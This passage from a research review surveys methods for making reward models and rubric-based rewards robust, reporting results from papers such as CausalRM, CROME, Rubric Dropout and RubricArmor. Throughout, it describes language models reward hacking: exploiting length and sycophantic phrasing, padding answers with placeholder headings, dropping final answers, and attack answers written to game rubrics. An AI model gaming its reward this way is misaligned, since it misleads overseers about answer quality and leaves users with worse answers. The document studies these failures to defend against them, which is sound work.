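One response is to penalise several features together. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, do this with a method called PRISM. They measure length and variety of vocabulary by simple rules and ask GPT-4o to rate features such as sycophancy. The loss is

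−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂ · Σ (correlation between score and feature j)²

K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting K requires a larger score gap on pairs where the shortcuts can't explain the rater's choice. The effect is mild. λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, so for a pair with equal scores, the subtraction strengthens the training signal by at most 5%. The correlation term acts on the bias more directly.

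The paper derives K from the theory of symmetry, treating changes such as lengthening an answer or altering its tone as a group of transformations. But training uses only measured features and soft penalties, not transformed answers, so the theorem that a correct symmetry strictly lowers error doesn't apply. The features include GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness and creativity, which are often good reasons for preferring an answer. Removing their correlation with the score could remove part of what the reward model should measure.

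Ye and colleagues tested PRISM on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. PRISM averaged 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model built on the same base model and 87.0% for the best competing model of that size. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of answers as well as their content, PRISM averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for a competing model built on the same base model. The competing models on RM-Bench had different training data, so we can't attribute these small leads to the method alone.

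RM-Bench also has hard comparisons, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. PRISM got 46.9% of them right, which is worse than guessing, while another model built on the same base got 53.0%. Yet PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on this benchmark. Some of RM-Bench's style differences are in formatting, which was not on PRISM's list.

### Separating the representation without a list

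In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid listing biases. Their method, CausalRM, converts the internal summary h into two shorter lists of numbers: z_c, with 128 numbers meant to hold what causes a preference, and z_n, with 512 numbers meant to hold everything else. The reward head receives only z_c, which is a hard constraint. The training loss combines

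- the preference loss, using scores from z_c
- a penalty on the amount of information in each list
- the error in reconstructing h from both lists together
- minus 0.05 times the loss of an adversary, a small classifier that learns to predict the rater's choice from z_n

The minus sign means that the rest of the model learns to make the adversary fail, which removes information about preferences from z_n.

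No term in this loss identifies what causes preferences. If longer answers win 80% of the comparisons, length predicts preferences, and the adversary could use any length information in z_n. The adversarial term therefore pushes length out of z_n, while the preference loss pushes it into z_c, where the designers don't want it. Only the information penalty on z_c counters this, by removing details that improve the predictions too little to offset the penalty. Zhao's toy model of a spurious feature had the same problem.

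The results are better than this argument suggests. On mathematics problems, after training on two datasets, CausalRM picked the better answer in 85.6% of comparisons from five new datasets, compared with 83.0% for an ordinary reward model. Every method did better on the new datasets than on held-out problems from the training sources, so the new datasets were also easier. In dialogue, CausalRM's accuracy on four unfamiliar datasets was 62.3%, compared with 59.7% for the ordinary model.

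To test the effect of sycophantic phrasing, the team added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both. The ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, to 59.2%, and CausalRM's fell by 1.7, to 70.6%. A version with one compressed list, no split and no adversary scored 66.8%, so compression alone accounts for about two-thirds of CausalRM's advantage. When the team removed both information penalties but kept the split and the adversary, accuracy fell to 46.0%. This fits the view that much of the benefit comes from limiting information.

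CausalRM also did better than the penalty from Wang and colleagues, which scored 67.1% in the same test even though its training included labels for the prefix. In mathematics, where the known bias was length, the average score varied across length groups by 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.09 for the penalty. Yang and colleagues ran both comparisons, and a team usually tunes its own method more carefully than a rival's.

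In the length test, the baseline reward models unexpectedly tended to give longer mathematical solutions lower scores. Subtracting points for length to correct the usual bias toward longer answers would have made this bias worse. Penalizing any dependence on length, in either direction, would avoid this problem, as would a method that assumes nothing about length.

CausalRM doesn't require a list of biases, so these experiments tested it on biases that its designers had not specified in training. But the designers tested only two, both well known, and one was a fixed phrase they inserted themselves. The paper reports no search for shortcuts that nobody had thought of.

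The paper does test optimisation-induced shift, by using each reward model to train a language model on mathematics. The version with one compressed list picked the better solution in 66.1% of held-out comparisons, close to the ordinary reward model's 67.9%. But the language model trained with it solved only 48.0% of problems, down from 66.9% before this training, because it had learned to write incomplete solutions without the required final answer. The small difference in held-out accuracy did not indicate that this would happen.

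In *PRISM* (unrelated to the earlier method of that name), Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) base their reward model on a different assumption, that one score can't represent raters who disagree. The model predicts a mixture of bell curves. The separate curves represent conflicting preferences, and their widths represent uncertainty, which reduces the influence of unreliable scores during training. They report better accuracy and generalisation than single-score models. Their assumption doesn't specify which features are spurious, so it could be combined with any of the other methods.

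### Training on edited pairs

A designer can also put the belief into the training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents CROME, which requires a list of what should matter instead of what should not. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash generates a list of five attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites existing answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Improved versions become the chosen answers in new comparisons, and worsened versions become the rejected ones.

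These edits are imperfect because a clearer answer may also be longer, so a reward model could learn from the edited pair that length is good. CROME counters this with neutral pairs, made by attaching two answers to one question to an unrelated question and labeling them a tie. For example, one answer about ocean tides might be accurate and long and the other wrong and short. Both are useless as replies to a question about baking bread, but they still differ in length, style and anything else a reward model might use as a shortcut. The tie label discourages the model from relying on those differences, without anyone having to identify them.

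For a tie, the loss is

−½ [log σ(gap) + log σ(−gap)]

where the gap is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero, and rises to 1.13 at a gap of 2. (The printed formula for the total loss has the sign of this term reversed, but the text says that the gap should be close to zero.) The total loss adds the ties to the ordinary preference loss with equal weight.

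Training on neutral pairs teaches a reward model to ignore style when both answers are useless, but doesn't directly teach it to ignore style when both are on topic. In the paper's example, a reward model has wrongly learned to favour bullet points, and the neutral pairs teach it to reward them only when the content is relevant. That model could still prefer the worse of two relevant answers because that answer has bullet points.

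Srivastava and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 comparisons, which the new pairs expanded to about 3.5 times that size. They compared CROME with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that adds a similar number of comparisons by using answers to other questions. They tested on RewardBench and on reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's texts in ways that should not change the correct choice, such as paraphrasing them, adding typing errors or appending irrelevant code. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the model versions that read both answers together and pick one.

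| Reward model | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| CROME | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

CROME had the lowest accuracy on held-out comparisons like those in training and the highest on both shifted sets. A developer who chose by held-out accuracy would have rejected it, just as they would have rejected the river networks that responded more plausibly to warming. Among versions that score each answer separately, CROME again came last on held-out data and first on the shifted sets, though by smaller margins. However, RRM beat this version of CROME by 3.3 points on RewardBench's hardest chat comparisons.

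CROME was not trained on any of reWordBench's alterations, yet it did better than the baselines on 21 of the 23 reported. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing biases that the designers had not named. However, people still devised the alterations, and the paper acknowledges that protection against very different shortcuts remains an open question.

The team also varied the neutral pairs while keeping the quality edits. Adding any kind of neutral pair improved on quality edits alone. Pairs with an unrelated question gave the best result on RewardBench, 5.4 points above RRM. On reWordBench, the best result, 12.5 points above RRM, came from rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. With these rewrites, the reward model sees relevant answers that differ only in style, which may explain why they helped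 more than unrelated questions when the test changed the wording. But they depend on the rewriting model matching the content exactly. The comparison doesn't show what neutral pairs would achieve without the quality edits.

Some of CROME's benefit comes from the editor's knowledge. When the smaller Gemma 3 27B replaced Gemini as the editor, CROME's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues reasonably take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method also matters, but losing half the lead suggests that the editor matters about as much.

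A theorem in the paper also states that the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. This would explain how a short list of causes could protect against a long list of unknown shortcuts. However, the theorem assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one, and the team introduced neutral pairs because this does happen. A list of five attributes may also leave out something that matters, as in the omitted-attribute theorem. CROME reduces this risk by keeping the original comparisons, which makes the list a soft constraint.

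To test optimisation, the team generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and had a reward model pick the best. On harmful requests, 32% to 33% of the selected answers complied for all three reward models when they chose between two answers. When they chose from 32, the share rose to 42.1% for the ordinary model, 41.7% for RRM and 39.4% for CROME. The team emphasises that CROME's advantage grew with the number of answers, but every reward model still selected harmful answers more often when it had more to choose from.

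In robotics, *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) applies this kind of knowledge when a new input arrives. It uses a language model to infer the purpose behind a person's demonstrations, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot encounters modelling clay, the language model matches it to the paintbrush from training because both serve that purpose, and the old reward function scores the clay as if it were the paintbrush. Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this did better than matching objects by appearance or by similar names. If the inferred purpose is wrong, the reward will be wrong, even though the reward function receives only familiar objects.

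### Two ways to compute the same score

Reward models also contain assumptions that nobody meant to add. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds that can share the same starting model, comparisons and loss. An explicit reward model uses a reward head, r = u·h. An implicit reward model, the kind that direct preference optimisation trains, uses the probability that the language model itself gives to an answer:

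r = β · log(probability of the answer now / probability before training)

One-word answers illustrate the difference. Suppose the raters always choose "Yes" over "No", and training leaves the summaries h unchanged. A language model has a separate list of weights for each word in its vocabulary, which determines how likely that word is. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of "Yes" and "No", so training changes only the weights for those two words. The relative probability of "Sure" and "Never" stays the same, so an implicit reward model gives them equal scores however long training lasts.

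An explicit model learns one direction that separates the summary of "Yes" from the summary of "No". If the summaries of "Sure" and "Never" differ in a similar way, the same direction ranks them correctly. For one-word answers, Razin and colleagues proved that the implicit model has an accuracy of exactly 50% on words absent from training, while the explicit model eventually ranks a pair correctly if the best separating direction for the training data does.

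With longer answers, the implicit model can do worse than guessing. The team derived how one training step on a chosen answer affects the score of another answer with a similar meaning. Words the two answers share tend to raise that score, but different words that could plausibly fill the same place can lower it, so rewarding one way of agreeing may penalise another. In a test with four expressions of agreement and four of disagreement, both kinds of reward model were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only 2% of the time.

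The team then trained both kinds of reward model from six language models on ordinary data and tested them on changes in wording and changes in subject. For UltraFeedback, the wording changes were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | No shift | 75.2 | 64.6 |
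| UltraFeedback (general chat) | New wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | No shift | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | New wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models did better on new wording, as the theory predicts. After training on chat, though, the implicit models were about ten points better on mathematics and code, and the paper leaves the reason for future work. Which kind seems more robust therefore depends on whether a developer tests with paraphrases or with mathematics and code. After training on mathematics, neither kind did much better than guessing on chat and code.

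### Do causal features generalise better?

The causal methods rest on the idea that features that determine quality will predict it better in new settings than features that are only correlated with it. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested this idea on tabular data instead of text. They used 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education, each with data from several domains. For each task, they used human knowledge to select the features that influence the outcome, then compared predictors trained on those features with predictors trained on all available features.

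The predictors that used all the features were more accurate than the causal predictors in every task, both in the training domain and in the new one. The causal predictors also lost at least as much accuracy in the new domain.

A feature can be useful for prediction without being a cause. A cough doesn't cause influenza, but it helps to predict influenza in any city. Suppose the causal features give the right diagnosis 75% of the time everywhere, and a symptom agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time in the training data. A predictor with access to both will follow the symptom. If agreement falls to 85% in another city, this predictor's accuracy drops ten points but is still ten points higher than that of a predictor using only the causal features, which stays at 75%. The causal predictor is more accurate only if agreement drops below 75%.

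Causal predictors are usually defended for this last case, on the grounds that they protect against the worst shifts. Nastl and Hardt studied differences between real populations, where nobody was trying to break the correlations, but optimising against a reward model can break them. Length may be a useful sign of quality in answers people wrote without trying to earn reward, and useless once a language model has learned that length earns reward. The results on the 16 tasks are therefore strong evidence against discarding features to prepare for ordinary new inputs, but weaker evidence about shifts caused by optimisation.

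Nastl and Hardt also removed the non-causal features completely, which is a hard constraint. CROME leaves the whole text available and only changes what the reward model learns from it. Its results on the shifted benchmarks differ from theirs, with accuracy slightly lower on familiar data but higher on unfamiliar data. But CROME also adds a capable language model's judgement about what makes an answer better, which no predictor in the 16 tasks received. RRM added a similar number of comparisons, so quantity doesn't explain CROME's lead, but this extra knowledge might.

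The mathematics experiment with CausalRM is more direct evidence on optimisation. The language model trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of held-out problems, compared with 67.8% for the one trained with an ordinary reward model. A language model trained with a third reward model, GoalRM, solved 72.5%. GoalRM changes how the model represents good and bad answers but does not separate causal from non-causal features, so about three-quarters of the improvement was possible without the causal assumption.

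## Training language models against written rubrics

The reward models described so far learned their scores from comparisons, and the designers' beliefs only influenced what they learned. With a rubric, those beliefs determine the whole score. Someone lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain, a language model checks the answer against each item, and a fixed formula combines the results into a reward. Developers use rubrics mainly for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check an answer against a key.

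### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as the share of the total weight that an answer earns:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a user asks how to treat a small burn, and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
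|---|---|---|---|
| Advises cooling the burn under running water | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Small burns don't normally need antibiotics. If draft B also included advice to take them, its reward would still be 1.00, because no criterion covers unnecessary treatment.

Gunjal and colleagues gave these weights to essential, important and optional criteria. They gave a weight of 0.9 to "pitfalls", which they worded so that an answer earns the points by avoiding a mistake.

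Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each prompt, often 16, and the grader scores them all. The software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and answers that scored below it less likely. Only score differences within the group affect training, so a criterion stops having an effect once every answer meets it, for example when they all advise cooling the burn.

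Training a language model against a rubric tests the rubric harder than scoring a fixed set of answers does. If one answer in a hundred recommends unnecessary antibiotics, a rubric that overlooks this fault will still look accurate on a test set. In training, the model may write a million answers, and any fault that tends to accompany a high score becomes more common, a change called optimisation-induced shift.

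### The case for rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on either medical or science prompts, about 20,000 of each. Stronger models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against them. In the comparison runs, GPT-4o-mini gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench and the training reward both use rubrics, so the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that the benefit extends beyond rubric grading.

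In a further experiment, the researchers trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 other prompts from it.

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Single score | 23.9 |
| Single score, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Generated rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Generated rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |

The best generated rubrics beat the plain single score by 12 points. Showing the grader a reference answer without any rubric accounted for 7.8 of those points, and turning that answer into criteria added the other 4.2. Rubrics written without a reference answer also helped, but a stronger model than the grader wrote them, so they probably passed on some of that model's knowledge.

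In the best method, the grader read all the criteria and then gave one overall score. This worked slightly better than adding up the criteria scores with fixed weights. It also makes the rubric a soft constraint, because the grader can still mark an answer down for a fault that no criterion covers.

Those comparisons did not include a trained reward model. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklists with two such models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They generated checklists for 130,000 real user instructions. A large language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every item, and small programs checked exact requirements, such as the use of a keyword. For each instruction, they sampled two answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained the model on the pairs by direct preference optimisation.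 They then repeated this using the reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to choose the preferred answers.

| Source of the choices | IFEval, all instructions followed (%) | InFoBench, requirements met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| Same grader, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 |

Only the checklist improved the model on all five benchmarks, although Skywork did much better on one of them, AlpacaEval. The most informative comparison is with the same grader used without the checklist, because nothing else differs. In that comparison, the checklist added 8 points on InFoBench.

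This training also optimized less strongly for checklist scores than GRPO would, because all the answers came from the original model. Even so, in early runs the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers added a criterion to every checklist that required a direct response in a suitable tone, without off-topic material, and gave it the maximum weight.

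Rubrics can also supplement rewards that a program can check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which a mixture of the two did better than either alone.

### Grader mistakes and gaps in the rubric

A bad answer can get a high rubric score because the grader credits it for criteria it doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these two problems separately.

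Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical or science prompts, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B grading its answers against rubrics. A panel of three more capable models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Because the rubrics and scoring formula were identical, any difference between the training score and the panel's score came from the graders. On a sample of answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

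Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training grader that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it did not rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. Training models with 14 and 32 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini produced a similar increase, so the problem was not limited to a small model.

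Results on HealthBench were similar. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% and stayed close to that score.

The graders made three kinds of mistakes, each about a third of the total. They accepted answers that met only part of a compound criterion, such as advice to cool a burn when the criterion also required a duration. They also credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted related points in place of the exact one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions, so splitting compound criteria might help with either grader.

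Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the decline without the panel. They had the model write an answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it assigned to that answer without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while GPT-4o-mini's score did not indicate that training should stop. However, the gap can close completely even if the model still has every fault that the rubric omits.

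### What the rubrics left out

The medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B had such faults. Using the rubrics, the panel preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
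| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted nearly 13,000 criteria by what the grader had to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that require the absence of a fault carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Multiplying these changes by the weights gives a gain of about 13.4 points from presence and a loss of about 0.2 from absence, so the increase in faults had almost no effect on the reward.

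Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion that checks whether something is present. This is similar to the example of the omitted-attribute theorem, where all the effort goes into completeness.

Answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but not a higher share of them. The judges' correctness scale ran from 7 for no errors down to 1 for five or more, so a longer answer would score lower even if each claim were just as reliable. A patient who reads more false claims is still worse off, but the fall of 0.85 in correctness doesn't show that the model's individual claims became less reliable.

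The judges without rubrics also had detailed instructions. Their prompt listed the five qualities in the table, and they had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That preference is reasonable, but someone who wanted the fullest possible answer might have preferred the trained model more often.

A better grader reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

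The harm was also smaller on HealthBench prompts, where overall quality fell by 0.24. HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults (22.5%), and Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller harm is consistent with that better balance. But the model was trained on the other rubrics, so HealthBench's balance can't have improved its answers.

No experiment in the paper retrained a model with a different balance of criteria, so the link between presence criteria and worse answers is correlational. Each combination of subject and grader had only one training run. The judges were all language models, and the panel members agreed with human experts about as often as GPT-OSS-120B did, so some of GPT-OSS-120B's "mistakes" may be disagreements between equally good graders. This matters less for the comparison with and without rubrics, in which the judges were the same.

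### Hiding some of the criteria

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rubric is harder to exploit if it keeps changing. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on prompts from a different dataset with different rubrics. Both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's score served as the reference.

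Without any remedy, the 8-billion-parameter model's reference score on medical prompts peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science prompts, the reference score fell more than 21 points from its peak within 600 steps. By then the model's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

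The remedy, called dropout, hides a random share of the criteria at each step and computes the reward from the rest. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so the comparison is fair.

Suppose answer A beats a rival on only one criterion, of weight 6, while answer B beats it on six criteria of weight 1 each. With the full rubric, both lead by 6 points. If dropout hides each criterion with 50% probability, both lead by 3 on average, but the standard deviation is 3 for A and only about 1.2 for B. Dropout therefore makes the reward less dependable for a trick that satisfies one criterion than for a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

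The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's reference scores in per cent. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria hidden | Medical peak | Medical late average | Science peak | Science late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria hidden, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. In the medical runs, hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

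Stopping training early would have helped more than dropout. On science, the model trained without dropout reached a best score of 67.5%, ten points above the dropout model's late average. A developer would need to check occasionally with a better grader to know when to stop, but this costs much less than using that grader throughout training.

Random hiding is less effective when criteria overlap. If two criteria ask for nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Grouping criteria with similar wording and hiding each group together raised the late averages by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science for the largest model. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers lowered the medical average to 27.0%, below the result with no remedy.

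Nearly every result comes from a single run. The only repeated setting was the 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, where one run with ordinary dropout averaged 23.1% and another averaged 26.2%. These runs differ by 3.1 points, which is more than the 1.9-point gain from dropout in the larger medical model, so that gain could be chance, though the 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

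### What generated rubrics miss

Having people write rubrics for tens of thousands of prompts is expensive, so language models usually write them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written and model-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers. The selection favoured difficult pairs, including some in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Human annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each of four models picked the better answer.

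| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Generated rubrics contained only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method. Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with 4 and 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two human criteria.

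One user asked what savings "120000 for 30 year" would produce, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate. The gap between generated and human rubrics was even larger on safety questions, where the generated rubrics often left out the need to refuse. Under one method, Gemini-3-Flash was right on 25% of these questions with generated rubrics and 91% with human ones.

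Gunjal and colleagues, however, found that training on generated rubrics worked about as well as training on human ones. Their result probably differs from RubricBench's because their generator had a reference answer, while the generators in RubricBench had only the instruction. The writer's knowledge of a good answer may therefore matter more than whether the writer is a human or a model.

Generated criteria can also reward a fault directly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks that require a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One task is to give a single probability that ivermectin prevents the specified COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence contains no trials of preventing infection. A generated rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. An answer that asserted 0.0% scored 100 out of 100,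 while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no such probability scored 36.

To test a rubric, the researchers showed it to Claude Opus 5 and asked for an attack, an answer written to score as highly as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the rubric to grade the attack and an honest answer. Claude Opus 5 then checked the attack against a list of permitted and forbidden claims. The rubric failed if the attack broke the list's rules and still scored at least as high as the honest answer. Rubrics from eleven generators failed on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks.

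On 45 harder tasks, failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%, while rubrics based on the list of permitted and forbidden claims never failed. Those rubrics had an advantage because the final check used the same list. Telling the generators to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered failures from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's reduction was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons.

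The measured failure rate also depends on which model checks the attacks. Qin and colleagues kept the same 45 rubrics, attacks and grades and changed only the model that looked for forbidden claims. The failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini-3.8-flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. There is good evidence that the flaw exists, but how often it occurs is uncertain.

### Finding criteria that nobody wrote

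In the burn example, the answer that recommends antibiotics meets all three criteria, so a perfect grader would give it full marks even if it used only a random selection of them. Better graders and dropout therefore don't solve this problem, although both make the existing criteria harder to exploit.

A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers errors that nobody anticipated, provided the grader recognises them, but it needs enough weight to influence training. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, criteria of this kind held 3.6% of the weight, compared with 70.6% for mentioning facts. A model could fail all of them and still score higher by adding material that met a few more of the others. The share of these correctness criteria that answers met rose slightly during training, from 36% to 39%, while the number of false claims increased,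 so the judges may have missed some errors.

Another approach is to search for missing criteria before training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, do this with a method called RubricArmor, in which several language-model agents attack and repair a rubric:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious fault.
2. A grader confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the fault is real and serious.
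3. A repair agent changes the rubric, and the grader confirms that the bad answer now loses marks.
4. A reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are still intact.

The process runs for up to seven rounds. In the paper's example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric covered only the name, and the repaired one also covers the location.

On nine sets of answer pairs, rubrics written directly by a model picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote answers but didn't try to make them bad. Writing answers and trying to make them bad therefore both seem necessary. On one benchmark, the number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the gain did not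 come from making the rubrics much longer.

The team then used the rubrics to train three models, and RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. Some of the leads were small. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, Qwen3-4B won 42.4% of comparisons after training with RubricArmor and 42.2% with the best competing method. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the figures were 24.3% and 22.8%. The length adjustment makes it less likely that the trained models won just by writing more. But the team did not track a proxy score and a reference score through training, so these results don't show whether the repaired rubrics prevent a late decline.

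Faults may also appear only after training has changed the model. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes methods that update the criteria during training, using the model's recent answers and failures. One of these, EvoLM, favours rubrics that help a fixed judge separate the model's preferred answers from its less preferred ones by a wider margin. Updating criteria in this way resembles the theoretical remedy of changing a proxy as the most valuable improvement changes.

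If a model began recommending antibiotics for small burns, such a method could compare an answer that did so with one that didn't, and then add a criterion to the rubric. It would have to do this while the model still wrote both kinds of answer, because comparing answers wouldn't reveal a fault they all shared.

Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubric also risks feedback loops between the rubric and the model, criteria that drift from their original purpose, and dependence on the evaluator. A changing rubric makes proxy scores from different stages of training hard to compare, so developers would need a fixed reference score to tell whether the answers had improved.

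Adversarial repair and updating can both add criteria that nobody wrote at the start, so they are the most promising remedies for gaps in a rubric. But they can only find faults that the judging model can detect. If that model also classifies antibiotics as necessary for small burns, it will not flag the advice, and the rubric will not change.

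## Transfer tests of probes on a model's internal activations

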